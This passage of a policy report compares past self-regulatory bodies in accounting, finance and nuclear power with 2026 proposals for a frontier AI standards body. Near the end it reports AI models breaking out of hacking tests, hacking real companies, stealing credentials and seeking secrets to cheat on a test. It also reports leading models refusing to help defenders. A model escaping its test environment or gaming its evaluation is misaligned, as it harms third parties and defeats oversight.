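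The agreement restored the money, but the reviews were still unfinished 19 months later. In a January 2002 letter, the board's chairman sought another organisation to take them over (Bowsher, 2002). By then the energy company Enron had collapsed after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five firms due for review. Nobody knows whether prompt reviews would have changed how Andersen treated Enron.

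On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, outlined a new, privately funded body to oversee accountants, with a majority of public members. The existing Public Oversight Board complained that nobody had consulted it. According to GAO (2002), the SEC had evidently developed the plan with the accountants' institute and the five largest firms. Three days after Pitt's announcement, the board voted to close. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, told Pitt that it could not oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so". The board shut down on 1 May.

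Before closing, the board recommended that Congress create an independent successor by law. The board wanted this successor to investigate wrongdoing and to carry out annual inspections of every firm with more than 100 public companies as clients (Journal of Accountancy, 2002). Congress adopted most of this proposal in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the Act created a non-profit corporation that exists until Congress dissolves it. Most of the new body's money came from compulsory fees on public companies, so the accounting firms could no longer stop an investigation by refusing to pay for it.

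This is the clearest case of funders using their money to obstruct oversight. Pooled dues protect a self-regulatory body from one unhappy member, but here the members' own organisation withheld the money for all of them, so limiting each member's share of the dues would have made no difference. The SEC's intervention helped, which suggests that a self-regulatory body with voluntary funding depends on a regulator willing to defend it from its own members.

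### Warnings about Stanford and Madoff

Bowsher later became a public governor of FINRA, and in 2009 he chaired a committee of governors that examined how FINRA had missed two enormous Ponzi schemes, frauds that pay earlier investors with money from later ones. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that FINRA had plenty of warning about one scheme and almost none about the other.

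Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, owned a bank in Antigua and a brokerage firm in Houston that belonged to the NASD and later FINRA. The firm's brokers sold the bank's certificates of deposit, which promised high returns from safe investments. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be a fraud.

In September 2003 an anonymous insider called Stanford's business a "massive Ponzi scheme" in a letter to the NASD. An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit were not generally securities, so he decided that the NASD had no jurisdiction and passed the letter to the SEC. The NASD's Dallas office, which examined Stanford's firm, could see a note about this decision in the database but not the letter itself, which nobody there read until May 2009.

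The examiner who led the Dallas office's 2005 inspection was suspicious. The bank paid the brokers 3 per cent of each deposit every year. In the examiner's experience, brokers usually got no commission for referring such deposits, and generally no more than $50 when they did. Then the SEC's office in Fort Worth sent a five-page letter explaining why the bank's returns were "too good to be true". A lawyer in the Dallas office believed that the certificates fell outside the NASD's authority, and the staff cut their investigation short. They fined the firm $10,000 for its advertising. Its customers had held about $1.5 billion of certificates the previous autumn, which at 3 per cent would bring in $45 million a year in commission.

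FINRA did not investigate the certificates as a possible fraud until January 2008. When the SEC stopped the scheme in February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in it. The SEC was also slow, since its Fort Worth staff were already investigating the firm by the end of 2004.

Bowsher and colleagues blamed confusion about FINRA's legal authority, poor record-keeping and an inspection programme designed for routine checks. They also considered a possible conflict of interest, because the head of the Dallas office until 2003 became Stanford's head of compliance in 2006. They found nothing to suggest that this had affected FINRA's later examinations.

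The committee's account of the missed warnings is believable because it was so embarrassing for FINRA. Its evidence that nobody protected Stanford is weaker, because the committee consisted entirely of FINRA governors and its lawyers interviewed only current employees. About half of the Dallas staff had resigned soon after the old director left, so the lawyers did not interview many of the people who knew the earlier history.

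Bernard Madoff was a much more prominent member, a former chairman of Nasdaq whose firm was one of its market makers. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* describes examinations of the firm at least every other year for two decades. Madoff ran the fraud, which cost investors an estimated $64 billion, through an investment advisory business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts. His firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts.

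The committee found no sign that FINRA had received a complaint about Madoff's fraud. But the SEC had made his firm register as an investment adviser in 2006, and the registration details were in a database that FINRA ran for the SEC. FINRA's examiners had no direct access to it. They did see large, regular payments from the firm to a related company that brought in investors, but did not find out what the payments were for.

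Bowsher and colleagues recommended that FINRA end its "virtual total reliance" on data from its members by checking that data with banks and auditors. Madoff's false statements, like the false pollution readings in Gujarat, had survived because nobody checked them against an independent source. A review published by the SEC (2009) concluded that the agency's own examiners would probably have discovered the fictitious trades if they had obtained trading data from anyone except Madoff.

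FINRA created an office to detect fraud. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum on the Report*, Ketchum promised a more comprehensive response to fraud. The committee also wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers, but Congress has not done so. Wider authority might have helped with Madoff, but FINRA already had the authority to question Stanford personally, as the committee pointed out, and did not use it.

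### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six and a half inches thick. In one place, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the hot, pressurised water inside, and the lining was not designed to do that. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water. GAO (2004) described the damage as the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

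The cooling water in reactors like this one contains boric acid, which can leak through cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* lists signs of a leak. Staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and early 2002 while the plant was running. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes clogged in a day, and from 1999 they collected rust. The plant had reduced its engineering staff from 218 to 123 in ten years. At least 11 times, it had postponed cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

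During a shutdown in 2000, the plant stopped cleaning the lid before all the acid was gone, partly to keep to its schedule. The plant's own auditors praised the cleaning as thorough after reading the paperwork, without looking at the lid or watching the video of it.

The task force reported that some third-party reviews had noted the plant's long history of leaks without recognizing that the symptoms were connected. It did not name the reviewers in that passage. INPO regularly sent teams to every plant, so it had several chances to discover the problem. Because its evaluations are confidential, the public cannot tell whether INPO's teams missed the warning signs or noticed them and failed to get the company to act.

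The NRC knew about many of the symptoms too. Its senior inspector at the plant learned in 2000 that there was acid on the lid, but did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and its regional office was busy with plants it considered worse. In late 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, the NRC wanted the tubes at Davis-Besse inspected by the end of the year, but the company wanted to wait until spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

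A public regulator adds the most protection when it doesn't share the private body's mistakes. In 1993 an association of utilities with this type of reactor assured the NRC that routine inspections would catch any acid damage long before it became dangerous. The NRC accepted this, and both made the same mistake of not checking how well plants carried out those inspections.

INPO was silent in public about Davis-Besse, but Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, describes a confidential INPO report, leaked to the New York Times, which warned utilities that the plant had put production ahead of safety and that others might be doing the same. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), written with an industry advisory group, cites Davis-Besse as one reason for the new principles. It blames the culture of the plants concerned and does not discuss why INPO's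 evaluations had failed to prevent the damage.

The NRC was more open about its own mistakes. Its *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and senior managers endorsed all but two. Because only the regulator's failings are public, Davis-Besse can easily look like a failure of government alone.

### Copying INPO after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama appointed a commission, which soon took an interest in INPO. World Nuclear News reported that its co-chairman, William Reilly, called nuclear self-regulation a "great success" at a hearing in August, but as a supplement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*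 quotes the head of a utility with a nuclear plant, who thought a similar body for oil would have spread the lessons about drilling "long before" the accident.

The witnesses who described INPO's record at the hearing were its current chief executive, Ellis, and its former head, Pate, so the commission's admiration is not independent evidence that INPO works. The commission was more useful when it considered what an oil industry version would need. Its staff proposed a body that could audit companies independently and both reward and sanction them, according to Insurance Journal (2010). They also argued that no lobbying group should run it.

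The commission had in mind the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry and also writes its roughly 500 technical standards. Its final report, as quoted by ThinkProgress, called the API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". The API adopted standards by consensus, which tends to produce rules that reluctant members can accept, and it had a record of opposing stricter safety regulation. A safety body inside the API would therefore have to criticise companies on behalf of an organisation whose job was to defend them. The ACC's Responsible Care programme has the same problem.

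Oil companies faced practical obstacles to copying INPO. Scientific American's *Safety First* points out that rigs work in more varied conditions and use a wider range of technology than the country's 104 reactors, so an inspector from one company might know less about another's equipment. The commission also thought oil companies might need an exemption from competition law to inspect each other. In testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee, it asked for self-policing to supplement government enforcement.

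The API did not accept that the accident reflected on the whole industry. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, the API's director of exploration and production policy, who objected to the commission "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing one incident. Nuclear executives had concluded from Three Mile Island that one company's accident did reflect on all of them. It may be unfair to blame careful drillers for BP's well, but firms that don't believe they share a reputation have less reason to pay for inspections of each other.

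In 2011 the industry did create a safety organisation, the Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the API. Using an existing association was probably quicker and cheaper than building a new one, but it meant that the centre lacked the separation the commission considered essential. This arrangement suggests that even a presidential commission reporting within a year of a disaster cannot count on an industry to set up an independent body voluntarily, though it does not prove that the centre does poor work.

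### How often such failures happen

Governments hold inquiries after something has gone wrong, so these cases show how self-regulatory bodies can fail but not how often they do. If INPO persuades a utility to fix a corroded pipe, there is no accident and nobody investigates. Nobody investigates a failure while it stays hidden either, and the pricing rule on Nasdaq stayed hidden for decades.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. At the time of the 2009 review, FINRA received about 25,000 complaints, tips and similar items a year and sent about 5,000 of them to its district offices. The five warnings about Stanford deserved much more attention than they got, but investigators who start from a known fraud cannot tell how many of the other warnings FINRA handled well. To estimate that, they would have to check what FINRA did about a random sample of old complaints, including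 those that led to nothing.

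## What frontier AI developers have built and proposed so far

The leading AI developers already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a non-profit funded by its members, and their representatives make up its board, much as utility executives make up INPO's. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses that affect their models.

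The Forum cannot inspect its members or punish them. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, but that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. FINRA has all three. INPO, however, inspects and grades every nuclear plant without a statute or a government supervisor. The Forum's members could have given it similar powers by agreement, though competition law may have made them cautious. The lack of a law therefore only partly explains the Forum's weakness.

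### The proposals of spring and summer 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the article in April on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The article starts from a collective action problem. A developer that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund its next model. No developer wants to take these losses alone, even if all of them would prefer that everybody tested more.

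Thomas proposes supervised self-regulation. Congress would create a new agency and require every company above a certain size to join the Forum, which would gain new powers as a self-regulatory body. The Forum would write the rules, and the agency would have the final say over them. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, the developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If those results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

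Thomas also thinks such a law could pass, because a self-regulatory body would give both industry and safety advocates something they want. AI companies and their allies want a federal law that overrides state laws on AI, but they need the support of safety advocates to get one. Safety advocates want enforceable rules, which industry can block. This is a reasonable account of how a bargain might work, but it depends on the companies agreeing with each other, and by the autumn they clearly did not.

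In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a follow-up to the April article, reports that Google adopted FINRA's structure and called its version a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, it wanted each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Anthropic proposed using financial criteria to decide which companies count as frontier developers. OpenAI argued that the government already has the core of the expertise it needs in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department.

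Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay in which he proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He told the news site Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year.

Days later, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that Trump administration officials were considering an independent regulator that would check the safety of AI models with input from industry. The new body would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

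The companies had a practical reason to want a settled system. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, but the companies had learned that the government could take a product off the market with little warning. They already had good grounds for the fear of government action that theories of self-regulation describe.

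In late July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body, and that design choices then being made would decide whether it worked. But the plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting by 李, adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. These accounts are compatible, but they come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to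 blame others for the failure.

The three companies had asked for federal supervision before they made plans that did not include it, which is some evidence that they do not only want to keep the government away. But it does not show that they were acting for the public's benefit. A federal law would also have bound competitors such as Meta and xAI, and a company that expects to follow strict rules anyway has a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow them too.

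### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

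SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. The promises may be the most useful place to start, because each company wrote its own and outsiders have trouble telling whether two companies have promised the same thing or whether either has done what it promised.

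李 lists several people the companies' working group had discussed for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

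A well-known chief executive from outside the industry could help SAFA, as Ellis thought an outsider helped INPO. But control of the board matters more, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. Some candidates also have ties to the industry. FINRA bars anyone with a material business relationship with a member from its public board seats. A director of the OpenAI Foundation would probably fail a similar test at SAFA, though a scientific adviser might not have a vote.

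Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but are not among the three companies planning SAFA. The working group had not decided how membership would work.

The group also had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add their own. If SAFA supplements CAISI's tests, the government can compare its own results with SAFA's, but if SAFA replaces them, the government will know less about whether SAFA is doing its job, as happened when the NRC cut back the visits that had let it check on INPO.

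The companies have not announced how they would divide the cost of SAFA or what it could do to a member that broke its rules. Reports describe FINRA as the model, but without a statute or a government supervisor, SAFA's legal position would be much more like INPO's. If companies could also leave freely, it would be closer still to Responsible Care. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry about risks. The chemical industry's early programme supports this concern, since it protected the industry's reputation without making its members' pollution fall any faster.

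### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The signers included the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Zuckerberg and Huang signed although they had opposed the administration's plan for a regulator.

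Under the accord, each company promises to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor to assess them, and have a committee of its board review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

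The accord's main steps take place inside each company, and none involves one developer inspecting another, although Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution audits. SAFA could reduce this problem by accrediting auditors, and reduce it further by assigning them to companies at random.

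Sending audit results to a committee of directors is sensible and resembles INPO's appeals to company boards, but at Peach Bottom such an appeal worked only after the government had closed the plant. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The table compares the Forum, the accord and the more detailed plans.

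| | Who belongs | Who pays | Government's role | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Companies that choose to join | Members | None | None |
| **Thomas, April** | Every developer above a legal threshold | Members, through fees | An agency approves rules and can overrule penalties | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban in extreme cases |
| **Thomas, July** | Every US developer above a legal threshold | Providers of computing power, who pass on the cost | As in April, and the agency can also write rules itself | Extra tests and monitoring from the body; fines and suspensions from the agency |
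| **SAFA** | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not announced | None planned | Not announced |
| **White House accord** | Companies that signed | Each company, presumably | A committee of about ten to watch over it | None |

### Who should belong, govern and pay

Any such body has to decide which companies count as frontier developers. In the July article, Thomas suggests starting with every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market had reached. That threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so the supervising agency should eventually replace it with a capability test.

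Thomas wants the agency, not the body, to control this membership threshold. Membership determines who has to comply and who can vote on the rules, so if the body controlled the threshold, existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. SAFA, by contrast, would develop its own criteria for which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers who had no part in writing its standards.

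In April, Thomas had argued that this danger is smaller in AI than among stockbrokers. Small brokers can struggle with the cost of compliance, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing will hardly notice the salaries of a few more safety staff. This is convincing for ordinary compliance costs, but a rule that delays a release by two months may cost the company far more in lost sales than it spends on compliance staff. Some rules are also harder for particular kinds of company. A developer of open-weight models, for instance, could not obey a rule to monitor every use of its model, because other people run the model on their own computers.

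Thomas changed the proposed board between the two articles. The April version gave each member company a seat and added independent directors. Thomas estimates that there would be about a dozen members, so the independents would need 14 seats for a majority of two, making a board of 26. In the July version, members elect a smaller number of industry governors, and the independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Elections also make it harder for one company to push through rules that favour it, but they would achieve less at a body with only three members, each of which would probably expect a seat.

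Under the July plan, a new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most existing independent governors. Thomas thinks this would produce governors whom both sides respect. It would also let the industry governors block anyone they found too critical, although an independent governor may need to displease the industry to be useful. FINRA's industry governors have no such veto, because the whole board makes these appointments.

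The change in funding is more important. Under the April proposal, developers would have paid fees to the body, while under the July proposal the money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, calculated as a percentage of what their customers spend on it. The law would set a minimum and a maximum. Frontier developers buy a great deal of computing power, so they would still bear much of the cost, but they could not withhold the money. Foreign companies that used American data centres would contribute too.

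This design would prevent a repeat of what happened in accounting, where the firms refused to pay for an investigation they disliked. It would be less effective against companies that both provide computing power and train frontier models, as Google does, because they would collect the charge and also be subject to the rules. Even so, a charge fixed by law gives a company much less influence than dues it can stop paying, and SAFA could not impose such a charge.

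Cost should not be an obstacle. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million. That is less than a tenth of what FINRA spends, and trivial for companies with AI budgets in the tens of billions.

### How strict it would be

Thomas argues that a self-regulatory body left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervising agency should therefore be able to demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and to write its own if the body's response is inadequate. This proposal follows the same logic as the model by DeMarzo and colleagues. American regulators already have parts of the power Thomas proposes. The agency that supervises the electricity grid's self-regulatory body can order that body to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, while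 the SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules.

Enforcement would consist mostly of examinations, in which staff would check how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. The examinations would also cover models used only internally, which can do damage before any customer has access to them. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a remedy. If they couldn't, the case would go to a formal decision, with appeals to the body's board, then the agency and finally a federal court.

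Thomas expects members to support strict enforcement because they want their rivals to face scrutiny. Each rule is more expensive for some companies than for others, so at least one will usually gain from its enforcement. But Nasdaq's market makers were also competitors, and they welcomed action against the small-order firms while tolerating the wide price gaps that benefited them all. AI developers could likewise be strict about each other's particular weaknesses and lenient about risks that all of them would find expensive to reduce.

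In the April article, Thomas argues that a body with a dozen members could catch wrongdoing more easily than FINRA, where a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But examiners visited Madoff's firm regularly and missed the fraud because they relied on what the firm told them. A small membership would give inspectors more time for each company, but they would still need direct access to its models and records.

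Thomas's July plan would also draw information from safety officers. Each developer would name its own officers, who would need a licence from the body to approve certain tests. Officers from different companies would form a committee that could take warnings straight to the board. They would be personally responsible for their approvals and would keep their licences if they changed companies, which might make it easier to refuse an employer. Employers would still pay the officers' salaries, so this arrangement would work best alongside inspectors whom the companies do not pay directly.

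### Whether to copy FINRA at all

An August article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that private experts should help to regulate AI but argues that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. It recalls that William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, imagined the stock exchanges leading while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" that it hoped never to use. But in 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become clear, Congress gave the SEC more control over the exchanges' rules and punishments. Private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly decided how they did it.

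The article predicts the same for AI because, if developers needed a private body's approval to release a model, one decision could cost a company billions of dollars. Courts allow a private body such powers only if the government supervises it closely, as FINRA's dispute with Alpine Securities shows. Closer supervision means more approvals, appeals and delays, which remove the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

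The SEC can take months to approve a FINRA rule, and a new AI model may be out of date by then. Thomas would let minor changes, such as an updated test, take effect immediately, while the agency kept the power to suspend them. This would help with routine updates, but a decision to block a powerful model needs careful review, even though the developer would want it quickly.

The Cato Institute article proposes several specialised private bodies instead of one. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but a government agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a release. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for all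 the bodies, so that companies could not simply look for the most lenient one.

Frontier models are general-purpose, so under this division the companies that cause most concern would have to deal with every body at once. The division would suit a model built for a single purpose, which would need to satisfy only the relevant body. The article also mentions the risk that people lose control of an AI system. No existing agency clearly covers that risk, so it would presumably fall to CAISI. Specialised bodies could still be better at testing, and they would avoid giving one organisation power over the whole industry.

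Thomas had criticised a related plan in April, under which companies would choose among competing private regulators certified by the government. Members would have a strong reason to police one another if one member's failure could cost the whole body its certificate, but this pressure would be weak in a specialised body with few members. The Cato Institute's plan could have the same weakness, though it would be less serious because a federal agency would supervise each body and could step in.

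### The constitutional objection

The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a FINRA-like regulator for AI would have the same constitutional flaw it sees in FINRA, that its officers are not properly appointed. Courts have so far mostly accepted FINRA's structure because the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions.

Thomas's design follows the courts' reasoning. The agency would approve every new rule, hear appeals and could bring its own cases, which should answer the complaint that a private body was using government power unsupervised. Thomas also wants the body to be independent of the president. Because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the private board for this. Governors would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

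The Foundation's objection is most dangerous to this part of the plan. If a court decided the governors were federal officials, the rules that protect them from the president would become another reason to strike the body down. If it decided they were private citizens, the body would survive only as long as the agency kept firm control of it, and the president controls the agency. The board could therefore slow political interference but probably not prevent it.

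SAFA would avoid most of this because it would have no federal powers. Nobody needs a government appointment to run a private organisation that companies join voluntarily. But without federal powers, SAFA could not make Meta or xAI obey its rules unless they agreed to join.

### Private standards and public regulation

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory body could supplement government regulation of AI but should not replace it. Steele worries that self-regulation could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. This objection applies more strongly to SAFA than to Thomas's plan, because Thomas's plan includes a government agency that could overrule the self-regulatory body and act on its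 own.

The record of the older bodies mostly supports Steele. The NRC had to close Peach Bottom, and the SEC had to investigate the NASD before the NASD acted against its most powerful members. But both agencies also missed serious problems, and Gadinis found that the SEC treated big brokerage firms more gently than small ones. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI needs independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. That would protect day-to-day oversight from politics, but somebody would still have to act when an auditor reported that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed.

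Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the advantages of a self-regulatory body, including industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. But Thomas argues that Congress has never done so in practice, and that it turns to self-regulation when it wants a regulator with these features. The body that Congress created for accounting in 2002 is a partial counterexample, because it is a private non-profit with compulsory funding but accounting firms do not control it. Congress could create a similar body for AI that borrows experts from developers but gives the developers no board seats.

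Any of these laws could take years to pass. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that allows competitors to make certain voluntary agreements without breaking competition law. Developers could form a body under such an agreement and send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow them. This would give SAFA a government check on its standards and a penalty for companies that ignored them, though the penalty would have little effect on a developer with few government customers.

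## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions that made self-regulation work

SAFA would have no law behind it, so it would have to rely on the conditions that made utilities listen to INPO. The chemical industry met fewer of these conditions, and Congress had to supply some of them for brokers.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Brokers | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One firm's failure hurts the others** | Yes | Yes, judging by share prices | Partly, since customers can choose careful firms | Through politics more than lost sales |
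| **Rivalry** | Little | Ordinary | Strong | Very strong |
| **Coverage** | Every utility | Members of the trade association | Nearly every firm, by law | Three developers planning a body |
| **Inspection** | Experienced peers | Self-assessment, later outside auditors | Permanent examiners | Feasible for security, unsettled for models |
| **Penalties** | Insurance and company boards | Expulsion from the association | Loss of the right to do business | None announced |
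| **Public backstop** | NRC | EPA and others | SEC | Strong powers, used unpredictably |

### Shared fate

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, the models found weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers, stole login details and searched for secret information that would help them cheat in the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

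Within about ten weeks, three other leading developers had admitted to similar accidents. Anthropic described four of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

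People at other companies treated OpenAI's accident as their concern too. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the rival developer Thinking Machines, asked OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript of what its models had done. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, thought that understanding the hack was essential to the whole industry's success and expected more incidents like it. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to respond by adding requirements on containing models to a bill that covers frontier developers in general, not just OpenAI.

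There is much less evidence that rivals lost business. A customer who stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google, whereas most people could not choose another electric utility after Three Mile Island. An accident may therefore bring a developer's rivals new customers. Hugging Face itself used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse the attack, because leading American models could not identify it as a defender and refused to help. Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, then argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", so the accident brought the makers of open-weight models favourable publicity.

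Barnett and King's share-price test would be hard to repeat for these incidents, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from other products. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could check whether their price falls when a competitor's model escapes.

Frontier AI developers seem to share political risk, since one company's accident can lead to rules for all of them. After a worse accident, they may also come to share commercial risk, just as chemical companies' stock prices became more sensitive to each other's accidents after Bhopal.

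### Rivalry

Most utilities served separate regions, so they could lend each other inspectors and compare methods without losing customers. AI developers mostly compete for the same customers. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier developers and said that one overtook another on some benchmark every week. Baasch called this a blessing, and it probably is for customers, but it adds to the pressure to cut testing short that Thomas described.

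This pressure may have contributed to the Hugging Face hack. The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier and that executives had pushed for faster testing (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Competition has also weakened the promises that developers made individually. Several had pledged to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these pledges, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Members of its review panel called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety policies across the industry.

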